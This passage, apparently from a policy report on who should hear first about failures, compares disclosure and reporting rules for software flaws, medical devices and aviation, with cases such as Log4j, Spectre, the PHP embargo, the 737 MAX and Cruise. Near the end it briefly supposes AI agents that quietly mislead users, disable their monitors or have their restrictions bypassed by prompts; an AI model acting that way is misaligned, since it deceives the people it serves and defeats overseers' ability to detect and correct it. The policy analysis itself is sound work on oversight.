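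Project Zero's own record is more direct evidence about deadlines. Its researchers had reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months or never came. The outcomes below cover the 1,927 flaws that it reported under a 90-day deadline between February 2015 and July 2025 and that vendors had either fixed or let run past the deadline.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
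|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed within a 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Many vendors can evidently meet a 90-day deadline when someone enforces it. The FDA has to notice a late device report and then decide to act, whereas Project Zero can simply publish the flaw. But the team has no figures for similar flaws it reported without a deadline in the same years. It also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over other people's. Part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for those other flaws, some of them possibly worse.

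Even Google misses the deadline. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, showed six overdue and unfixed flaws on 3 November 2026. Five were in Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and two of those had been open for 231 days. The list at least lets outsiders see these delays, whereas they could not have seen that the device reports were late.

### Telling governments before there is a fix

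Embargoes traditionally keep flaws secret from most governments as well as from attackers. But since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours, even if nobody has exploited it and no fix exists. The rules also restrict early publication and bar people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

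The Log4j case tested those rules within three months. Log4j is a free tool, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, that records what a program does. Programmers had built it into a huge number of products. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately told the foundation that an attacker could use Log4j to take over a computer. By 9 December attack code was circulating in public.

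China's industry ministry said it first heard of the flaw that day, from other security organisations. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba had told the people who could repair the tool, as the usual procedure requires. It may not have broken the 48-hour rule either, since that rule applies to a product's maker and Log4j was Apache's product.

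A report within 48 hours would have reached the ministry by 26 November, 13 days before the public knew. Officials could have used those days to protect Chinese networks or to break into foreign ones. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced reports from the ministry's database to bodies connected with China's civilian intelligence service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j, also worried that the rule could give Beijing time to exploit flaws before anyone else could patch them.

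The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires early reports too, but only after an attack. As ComplexDiscovery explains, once a manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw, it must notify its national computer security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. If a researcher reports a flaw privately and nobody has exploited it, the manufacturer doesn't have to notify them. The Act has a similar procedure for severe security incidents.

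Suppose a router maker learns at 10:00 on Monday 5 October 2026 that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product, and it releases a fix on 26 October.

| Report | Due | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 10:00 on Tuesday 6 October | That attackers are exploiting a flaw, and where the product is on sale, if known |
| Notification | 10:00 on Thursday 8 October | General information on the product, the flaw and any protective steps |
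| Final report | 9 November, 14 days after the fix | Severity, effects, what the maker knows about the attacker, and the fix |

The last deadline, for the final report, runs from the date a fix or workaround becomes available. If the manufacturer never produces one, no final report is due, although the national team can ask for updates. The Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. This may do more good than the report to the authorities, because users can disconnect a router while they wait for a fix.

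The duty to report began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act's other rules apply (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). ENISA's online platform opened that day. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, ENISA published the platform's address and user manual only the day before and had not released the tutorial videos it had promised. ENISA also postponed voluntary reporting without setting a new date, so the platform opened with no way to report near misses or unexploited flaws.

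ENISA advises companies to register only when they need to file. A company that follows this advice will first deal with the login and account checks during an attack, with 24 hours to send its warning. A prudent company would at least work out beforehand who will sign in and which national team is responsible. The information available so far is mostly about whether the platform opened and how to use it, with little on whether the reports have protected anyone.

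### A store of secrets as a target

More than fifty security experts objected to the EU plan in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that dozens of government agencies would hold a live list of unfixed flaws, which spies or criminals might steal and the governments might use for surveillance. They also feared that researchers would stop reporting flaws to vendors if the vendors had to pass them on to governments.

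Governments have lost such secrets before. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency in April 2017. The next month, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

Supporters of the EU rule can reply that its reports concern flaws that attackers already know. Someone who stole these reports would learn less than from China's collection, which includes flaws nobody has attacked. National teams can also delay passing a report to other countries, under conditions set out in a supplementary European Commission regulation. The early warning does not have to explain how to exploit the flaw.

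Attackers also target vendors' own stores of bug reports. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read about 185 confidential bug reports on its Firefox browser, and had probably used one of the flaws to attack users. Withholding reports from governments therefore removes only some of the risk. But even when one criminal group is already known to be exploiting a flaw, a stolen EU report could help a second group do the same.

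The objection is strongest against sending technical details to many agencies early. It is much weaker against sending a short notice that a named product is under attack. An AI regulator could likewise learn that prompts had bypassed a model's restrictions without receiving the prompts themselves.

### Inside and outside the Spectre embargo

Spectre and Meltdown were design flaws in most modern processors that let one program read passwords and other secrets belonging to another. Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services all had to work on the repairs, so Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline to 216 days. The companies planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, but press reports and public clues in Linux code forced them to do so on 3 January.

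Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and some Linux developers knew about the flaws during the embargo. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Intel had also told certain Chinese companies, including Lenovo and Alibaba. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system were among those who could not start work until the news broke, although their customers used the same processors as Amazon's and Microsoft's customers.

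The US government heard about the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress that it had warned only companies that could help with repairs, and that it had seen no sign of attacks. CERT/CC was not told in advance either. It first advised the public to replace the processor, which few owners could do, but soon changed its advice to installing updates.

Intel's rule of telling only those who could build a fix is too narrow a test for who should hear before publication. There is a good case for the rule, because the secret had to be kept for seven months and hundreds more recipients would have made a leak more likely. But CERT/CC had to advise the public on the day, and it could have done that better with a few days' notice.

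No public evidence shows that China's government learned about the flaws through those companies. Still, Intel gave foreign firms information that its own government didn't have, and doing so today would be riskier because of the 48-hour rule. Microsoft reached that conclusion in August 2025 and stopped giving advance attack code to security firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government.

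### When an embargo hides an incident

Uber used the process for disclosing software flaws to conceal a data theft. In the autumn of 2016, two men found login details in the company's code and downloaded data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers. They emailed Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, and demanded money. Days earlier, Sullivan had testified to the US Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating an older breach at the company.

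Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. It also had them sign secrecy agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Riders, drivers and regulators heard nothing until November 2017, when a new chief executive announced the breach. Uber paid $148 million to settle with US states, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and concealing a crime.

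On paper, an outsider had found a weakness, told the vendor privately, collected a reward and kept quiet while staff fixed it, but this case also involved stolen data. An embargo protects users from attackers who do not yet know about a flaw. These attackers had already used it, so secrecy only stopped the affected parties from protecting themselves. Anyone who handles a confidential report should therefore first check whether someone has exploited the flaw. If so, the finder's promise of silence should not delay any notice the company owes to the affected parties or to a regulator.

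### AI discovery and shorter deadlines

A 90-day embargo depends on nobody else finding the flaw in that time, and AI models have made that less likely. Anthropic says it is seeing more cases of someone independently finding a flaw it has already reported. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which is why Project Zero dropped the 30 days it had allowed for installing patches.

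Vendors will find the new deadlines hard to meet. Project Zero's list for 2026 included 57 closed reports by 3 November, with a median time to close of 42 days. Vendors closed 36 of them within 60 days but only 19 within 30, so two thirds would have become public without a fix under the 30-day limit planned for 2028. The list omits reports that were still open, so the true figures are probably somewhat worse.

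AI can help write patches too, and Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages to give vendors time to improve. Some vendors told the team that an abrupt change would lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones from other sources, and that vendors who could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Both effects seem likely, and the first has already happened under the 90-day rule.

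Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, show how hard the choice can be. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's developers had known of one since an audit in 2024. Work on it repeatedly stalled because they could not agree on a repair that would not break other software, and because nobody had shown that attackers could use the flaw to take control of a server. A publication deadline might have forced a decision.

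On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws to the PHP project. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. The repair became the PHP Foundation's top security priority, and the project released it on 21 October, 71 days after the report. Under a 30-day limit, the details would have come out on 10 September, 41 days before the fix. Keeping the flaws secret for 71 days was also risky, because several teams had found them and an attacker could have too.

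The embargo broke down just before the release. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. Chainguard, a company that had received the patch early so it could prepare its customers, then released software containing the fix before everyone else. Attackers could study that software while other PHP users had no patch to install. Hundreds of websites went offline that day.

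Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports and calls the release a mistake. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, the better response was to ask the PHP project to release the fix for everyone. An embargo's terms should specify in advance who can end it early and on what evidence.

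OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for flaws in widely used software, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes.

1. The software's maintainers and a few technical partners confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that can protect many users, such as hosting companies, get time to prepare.
3. Governments hear. In the PHP case these included the White House, CISA and authorities abroad.
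4. Once the plan for release is firm, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, those involved publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers decide who gets early access. They consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret, and they share only the details it needs for its job. Under those criteria, CERT/CC and some of the smaller cloud companies would have had a strong claim to hear about Spectre early. The plan does not yet set a length for embargoes, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers for their views.

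## Aviation: investigators hear at once, and near misses go to a neutral body

Airlines tell an investigator about a crash before anyone knows the cause, because they can't keep the crash secret and urgently need to protect the evidence. A crash is usually public within the hour, whereas people who find software flaws can often keep them secret until a fix is ready.

In the United States, airlines report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates but does not regulate. Manufacturers report dangerous defects to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report near misses to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them.

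### Accidents

The eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires the operator, usually the airline, to report them.

1. The operator notifies the nearest NTSB office immediately, by the fastest means available. It must do so after an accident, meaning that someone aboard died or suffered a serious injury, or that the aircraft took substantial damage. It must also report certain incidents that may have hurt nobody, such as a fire in flight, a flight control failure or an airliner landing on the wrong runway.

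2. This initial notice gives the aircraft, the time and place, the numbers of dead and injured, and any dangerous cargo, as far as the operator knows them. It does not have to give a cause.

3. The operator preserves the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings, the maintenance records and its own internal memoranda. Until the NTSB takes custody, people may move wreckage only to free someone, to protect the public or to prevent further damage, and they should photograph or sketch it first if they can.

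4. The operator files a written report within 10 days of an accident, with a statement from each crew member who is fit to write one. For a listed incident, it files a report only if the NTSB asks.

5. The NTSB investigates, publishes its findings and recommends changes. It cannot order anyone to make them.

An airline needs little judgement to decide whether to notify investigators, because it only has to know that somebody on the aircraft died. A device manufacturer has to judge whether its product may have contributed to a death, which leaves far more room to filter reports slowly or in its own interest, as happened in the medical device cases.

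In January 2010 the NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) added several incidents to the list that operators must report to the NTSB immediately, including engine failures that throw debris out through the side of the engine. Airlines already had to tell the FAA about engine failures, but the NTSB had lost critical evidence when it heard late, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2010). Adding these failures to the list also required operators to preserve the parts and records. Telling a regulator is therefore a poor substitute for telling an investigator, unless the report to the regulator also triggers a duty to preserve the evidence.

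Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, extends the notice across borders. The country where the accident happens must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home country, even if some details are missing. It normally leads the investigation, and the other countries can each send a representative with access to the evidence. The investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. Their sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they do not assign blame.

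### Design defects

Under section 21.3 of the FAA's rules on aircraft certification, a manufacturer must report a defect within 24 hours of determining that the defect has caused one of 13 listed problems, which include engine failures, brake failures and fires. It must also report a defect that could cause one of these problems if the product has already left the factory's quality checks. A report due at the weekend can wait until Monday. The manufacturer need not report an event that it attributes to bad maintenance or that someone else has already reported to the FAA or the NTSB.

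A 24-hour deadline does little good if the company decides when the 24 hours start. The FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* puts collecting information and investigating the event before the decision on whether to report it, so the clock can start late. Suppose an employee notices a cracked part on 1 March 2026, and engineers determine on 15 April that it could cause an engine failure. The report is due on 16 April. Under the FDA's 30-day rule for medical devices, which starts the clock when any employee learns of the problem, a comparable report would have been due on 31 March.

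Once the FAA knows of an unsafe design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground every aircraft of that type. The manufacturer must supply the data the FAA needs to write one. The FAA also keeps a register of US aircraft and their owners, so it knows whom to contact.

### The flight that others could have warned

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and high wind. The controller cleared it for the approach 44 miles out, without stating a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much nearer the runway. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died.

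About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline, which NASA (2017) identifies as United, had made the same mistake in the same place and landed safely. The crew worked out afterwards that they had descended too early, and reported it under a company programme that promised anonymity and no punishment. The airline then warned its own pilots that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their altitude, but TWA's pilots never received the notice.

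NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the near-miss system to this gap between airlines. But the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) shows that the regulator had heard too. The other airline contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles, and the airline's representative came away believing that controllers would give this clearance about 30 miles out and would normally watch the aircraft on radar. Several of the airline's pilots then read the approach chart correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend that the FAA change anything.

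TWA had also written to the FAA in July 1970 that unclear clearances could be disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers a warning about the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the warning six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor in the crash.

A shared warning might well have saved the flight, because TWA's pilots would have known about the specific trap at Dulles. But the FAA had known about the general hazard for more than four years and had not dealt with it, and better notification could not have made up for that failure.

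Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked for a reporting system with immunity. The FAA started one in the spring of 1975, but pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. That August, the FAA agreed that NASA would receive and analyse the reports instead. The new system opened in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

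### How a near-miss report travels

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules for the NASA system, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

1. Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report, on paper or online. Airlines can also forward copies from their own internal systems.

2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the NTSB and the FAA. In both cases the names stay on.

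3. NASA stamps the strip that identifies the reporter and returns it as a receipt. Before doing so, its staff can contact the reporter with questions. Except for accidents and crimes, NASA keeps no copy of the strip.

4. Analysts delete every detail that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. If the danger is urgent, NASA then alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

5. NASA adds a selection of reports to a public database. The FAA's *Business Rules* puts the share at less than 20%.

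The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for identities and not to use the reports in enforcement, except those about crimes and accidents. It also waives the penalty for some violations it discovers in other ways. To qualify, the reporter must have broken the rule inadvertently, with no crime, accident or lack of competence involved. They must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within 10 days of the event, or of when they should have known about it.

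For example, a pilot drifts below her assigned altitude on 2 March, realises it at once and reports it to NASA on 9 March. On 20 March the FAA finds the mistake in its radar records. The agency can still record a violation, but if she meets the other conditions and shows her stamped strip, it will not fine her or suspend her licence. If she had waited until 16 March to report, NASA could still have learned from her report, but she would have had no right to the waiver.

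Anonymity doesn't cover accidents, which can surprise an honest reporter. Under the NTSB's definitions, a broken arm is a serious injury, and a serious injury to someone aboard makes the event an accident. A captain who writes to NASA about turbulence that broke a flight attendant's arm is therefore sending a named report to the regulator. A system that promises anonymity has to make such limits clear before people file.

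### Volume, alerts and bias

NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, including 13 about airports and 5 about aircraft or their equipment.

NASA's September 2025 *Supporting Statement*, written to renew the agency's permission to collect reports, puts the volume at about 126,000 aviation reports a year. The contract to process them costs about $3 million, or around $24 a report. That is far less than the cost of an accident, although it excludes what airlines spend on their own systems.

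According to the same statement, airlines forward about 107,100 of the yearly reports, or 85%, so most reports have gone to the employer first. NASA argues that people will speak freely because they can report to it without going through an employer or a regulator. Though less used, this direct route may matter because it gives a pilot an alternative if her airline ignores a report or punishes people for making one. It is also the obvious choice for private pilots, who have no airline to report to.

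The reports cannot show how common a hazard is. The FAA warns that some people do not know the system exists, that some groups are keener to report than others, and that some reporters may be trying to reduce their own blame. It therefore advises against using the data for trends. Airline pilots filed 53% of the February reports and mechanics filed 3%, but this difference does not show that maintenance is safer than flying. If reports of a certain mistake double in a year, pilots may be making it more often or may only be more willing to admit it.

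NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports. Flight recorders show that even experienced pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. The system is still good at finding unnoticed hazards, because one clear report can be enough to start an inquiry.

Its effect on accidents is hard to establish. NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit conversation at critical stages of flight, and to cockpit collision-warning systems. But NASA also concedes that nobody can count the accidents the reports prevented. US air travel has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and pilot training have also improved.

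### The European deadlines and just culture

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff in the EU to report listed events, including many near misses. It covers events that endangered an aircraft or people, and events that would endanger them if not corrected. Anyone can report other events voluntarily.

1. The employee reports to the employer within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event. Staff can also go directly to the authority.
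2. The employer reports to the national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.
3. The employer analyses the event. If it finds a safety risk, it sends the authority any preliminary results and planned action within 30 days of the employee's report. The final results should normally follow within three months of that report.
4. The authority enters the event in a shared European database within 30 days of receiving the employer's report, as EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* explains. EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency.

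If everyone uses all the time available, a near miss at 10:00 on Monday 2 March 2026 leads to these dates:

| Action | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Employee tells the airline | 10:00 on Thursday 5 March |
| Airline tells the authority | 10:00 on Sunday 8 March |
| Airline sends its preliminary analysis | 4 April |
| Authority enters the event in the European database | 7 April |
| Airline sends its final analysis | 5 June, in principle |

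The authority hears about an event within six days and gets the analysis later, so the airline's investigation does not delay the notice. An official evaluation of the Regulation, published by EU Monitor, found no evidence that organisations generally miss the 30-day limit, although many in the industry called it too short. Other European authorities may not see the event for five weeks, so the database works better for finding patterns than for warning the next crew.

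In the EU, the authority that receives reports may also be the regulator, so the EU relies on just culture to make reporting feel safe. This is the rule that people who report honest mistakes are not punished. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and the state may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only because of a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or an obvious and serious disregard for safety.

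National criminal law can also override the limit on state proceedings, so a pilot might still be prosecuted after a serious event. Every employer must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff, and each country must name a body to which staff can complain. These rules protect people only if they trust their employer and that body to apply them. In the American system, NASA gives reporters extra protection by returning the strip with their name on it, so it has no name to reveal.

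### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. It had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA group that decided on pilot training agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the understanding that it worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. By then Boeing had extended it to low speeds. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the staff responsible for training said they did not. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training light. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

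By August 2017, Boeing had also found a software error in the alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. These sensors measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Because of the error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional display, about a fifth of the fleet. Boeing decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines for more than a year.

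The 24-hour rule probably did not require Boeing to report the missing alert, because a missing alert is not clearly one of the 13 listed problems and Boeing had concluded that it was not dangerous. Like Guidant, Boeing knew about the defect and also decided whether it mattered.

| Date | What happened | Who heard |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2018 | A faulty sensor triggers MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew recovers | The airline, through an incomplete maintenance entry |
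| 29 October | The same aircraft crashes and 189 people die | Indonesian investigators, the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing |
| 6 and 7 November | A Boeing bulletin and an FAA order describe the symptoms and the response without naming MCAS | Airlines and pilots |
| 10 November | Boeing explains MCAS | Airlines, which pass it on to pilots |
| November | Boeing discusses the inoperative alert | The FAA |
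| December | FAA staff estimate that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix | The FAA; the public hears a year later |

The Lion Air flight of 28 October resembled part of the TWA 514 case. Its crew stopped the nose from dropping by switching off the electric trim, the motor that MCAS used. They did not record that step, or the stall warning that had continued through most of the flight, in the maintenance log. The next crew took off without that information. Indonesian investigators later classed the flight as a serious incident that needed its own investigation. They also found that a working disagreement alert could have helped mechanics identify the bad sensor.

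After the Lion Air crash, investigators and regulators in several countries heard at once, and within about a week Boeing and the FAA suspected the sensor and MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, assuming that pilots who had been warned would cope. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way and killed 157 people. Its crew had switched off the electric trim, as the bulletin instructed, but could not control the aircraft by hand. When they switched the trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

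Faster notice to the FAA after the first crash would not have helped much, since the agency already knew enough to ground the fleet. But the FAA's training staff might have insisted on simulator sessions if they had known about the low-speed version of MCAS in 2016. Airlines and passengers could have made their own decisions in December 2018 if the FAA had published its risk estimate. After the second crash, several regulators were informed, so China could ground the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March without waiting for the FAA, which grounded it on 13 March.

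American pilots reported concerns to NASA's near-miss system in late 2018, after the first crash. One captain called the flight manual almost criminally insufficient. The *Dallas Morning News* found these reports after the second crash. Before the first crash, pilots could hardly have reported a problem with software they did not know was on the aircraft.

In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the two men in 2022, and prosecutors did not charge the other. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. They must do this before approval, whether or not they think something is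 wrong.

### What AI would have to build first

Anyone who proposes copying aviation's system for AI has to deal with several differences, including what gets recorded. Airliners carry crash-protected recorders that must capture a prescribed set of measurements. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the EU AI Act requires logs but does not specify fields for an agent's tool calls or changes to its memory. The Act's minimum storage period is six months, so the logs may be gone before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. An order to preserve evidence at the first sign of trouble is useful only if the system recorded the relevant data and still has it.

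Crashes are also hard to miss. An airline can follow a list of events such as deaths, fires and collisions, while an AI agent that quietly misled its user may leave no sign an outsider would notice. Some AI events could still go on such a list, such as an agent disabling its monitor or entering another company's network, because a developer can recognise them without knowing why they happened.

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and every aircraft has a registered owner. A regulator can therefore warn every owner. The most capable AI models also come from a few companies, but nobody keeps a register of downloaded copies.

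The NTSB can take custody of evidence and criticise the regulator, as it did after the crash of TWA Flight 514. By contrast, a developer that dislikes an AI evaluator's findings may be able to end the evaluator's access.

Immunity would also need rethinking. The FAA can offer a pilot something valuable in return for a report because she has a licence to lose, but AI engineers generally don't need one. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information, and a regulator's promise not to fine them would not protect them from either.

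## How the order affects cover-ups, repair time and what regulators learn

The usual procedures for medical devices, software and aircraft each put someone different first. The device and aviation columns below describe the US rules.

| | Medical devices | Software flaws | Air accidents | Aviation near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to hear | Manufacturer, and the FDA too if a patient dies | Vendor | Airline | Usually the airline, otherwise NASA |
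| First outside body to hear | FDA | A coordinator or partners with early access, if anyone | NTSB | NASA |
| Deadline | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if urgent | Publication after 30 to 90 days, where the finder sets a limit | Immediately | None, but 10 days to qualify for the penalty waiver |
| Protection for whoever reports | A report is not an admission of fault | No general protection, though some vendors promise not to sue | None | NASA removes names, and the FAA waives some penalties |
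| When the public learns | When the FDA publishes the report or the maker announces a recall | After the fix, or when the deadline passes | Usually within the hour | When NASA publishes a selection of reports, without names |

The table can't show which order works best, because these industries differ in too many other ways. For example, an airline could not hide a crash under any rules. Single cases can show how an order fails, but not how often. Studies that follow many companies under one law provide better evidence.

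### When hiding a failure pays

A company that knows of its own failure can report it or keep quiet. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it will do which. In their basic model, an authority inspects a share of firms at random, and an inspection always finds a violation if there is one. A firm that reports itself pays a fixed penalty and avoids inspection. A firm that keeps quiet pays nothing unless the authority catches it. It therefore reports only if:

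penalty after reporting ≤ chance of detection × penalty for hiding

Suppose the penalty for hiding is $1 million, roughly the maximum for a first violation under the new state AI laws, and the authority catches 20% of those who hide. Hiding then costs $200,000 on average, so a firm will come forward if it expects to pay $150,000 after reporting, but not if it expects to pay $300,000.

The authority can set the penalty for reporting at $200,000, or slightly less. Breaking the rule costs a firm about as much as before, so deterrence stays the same, but the authority needs fewer inspections. If 100 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule and each inspection costs $10,000, then without self-reporting the authority inspects 200 firms for $2 million and finds about 20 violations. If all 100 violators report, it inspects 20% of the other 900 for $1.8 million and knows about every violation.

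Many companies fear the publicity more than the fine. The table below assumes that the authority does not fine firms that report. In every row after the first, the firm also loses $500,000 in business if the failure becomes public, unless the row gives another figure.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only, 20% chance of detection | $0 | $200,000 | Report |
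| Lost business as well | $500,000 | $300,000 | Hide |
| Chance of detection rises to 44% | $500,000 | $660,000 | Report |
| 20% chance, but an exposed cover-up loses $3 million in business | $500,000 | $800,000 | Report |
| 20% chance, but the authority keeps reports confidential | $0 | $300,000 | Report |

In the second row, the firm hides the failure even though the authority has waived the whole fine. A regulator that offers leniency may therefore get few reports if it also publishes them with the company's name.

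The order of notification can change whether a company covers up a failure. If a deployer also knows about the failure and has a separate 30% chance of exposing it, the chance that both the authority and the deployer miss it or stay silent is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. That leaves the 44% chance of exposure in the third row, which makes a cover-up too risky even though the fine is the same. Confidentiality also encourages reporting, but it leaves the public uninformed, as the FDA's unpublished lists of stapler malfunctions did.

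The model assumes that a firm knows it has broken a rule and can estimate its chance of being caught. Guidant knew about its defect, but Philips says it did not understand the complaints it received until years later. A larger fine for hiding a failure has little effect on a company that has not recognised the failure. The model also treats reports as truthful. *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019) extends it to regulators that cannot adjust penalties finely enough to make everyone tell the truth. The paper finds that punishing the lies they detect still improves behaviour.

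### Factories that reported their own violations

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find violations through their own audits. Companies must report the violations within 21 days and usually correct them within 60. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious actual harm.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) compared 688 facilities that had reported themselves with facilities in the same industries that had not. Both groups had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The main outcome was the number of abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks.

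| Change after self-reporting, relative to similar facilities | Abnormal releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities that reported themselves | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Those with a clean recent record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Those with recent violations or enforcement actions | No significant change | No significant change |

The 20% drop is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, in a group that had averaged 1.7. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) also found better compliance with the law and concluded that the lighter scrutiny was deserved.

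Self-reporting may not have caused these measured differences. A factory that hires a capable environmental manager might start reporting violations and also spill less. The facilities also supplied their own release figures. Because nobody can count the violations that companies kept secret, the study does not measure how much leniency reduced concealment.

The violations companies disclosed were mostly minor. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined cases from 1994 to 1999 and found that more than 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping. Leniency can evidently get companies to admit small violations, but it may do little to reveal the failures they most want to hide.

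Companies could not be sure how the EPA would react, either. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported its own violations. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes one mistake is probably making others. An AI regulator that wants voluntary reports should put in writing what a developer gains by sending one.

### Cruise, October 2023

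Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise said afterwards, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride services (Cruise, 2024). Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the other driver, and Cruise's managers were determined to correct them. Staff had a video clip ready for reporters by 10:04 p.m. but didn't contact a regulator until 12:45 a.m.

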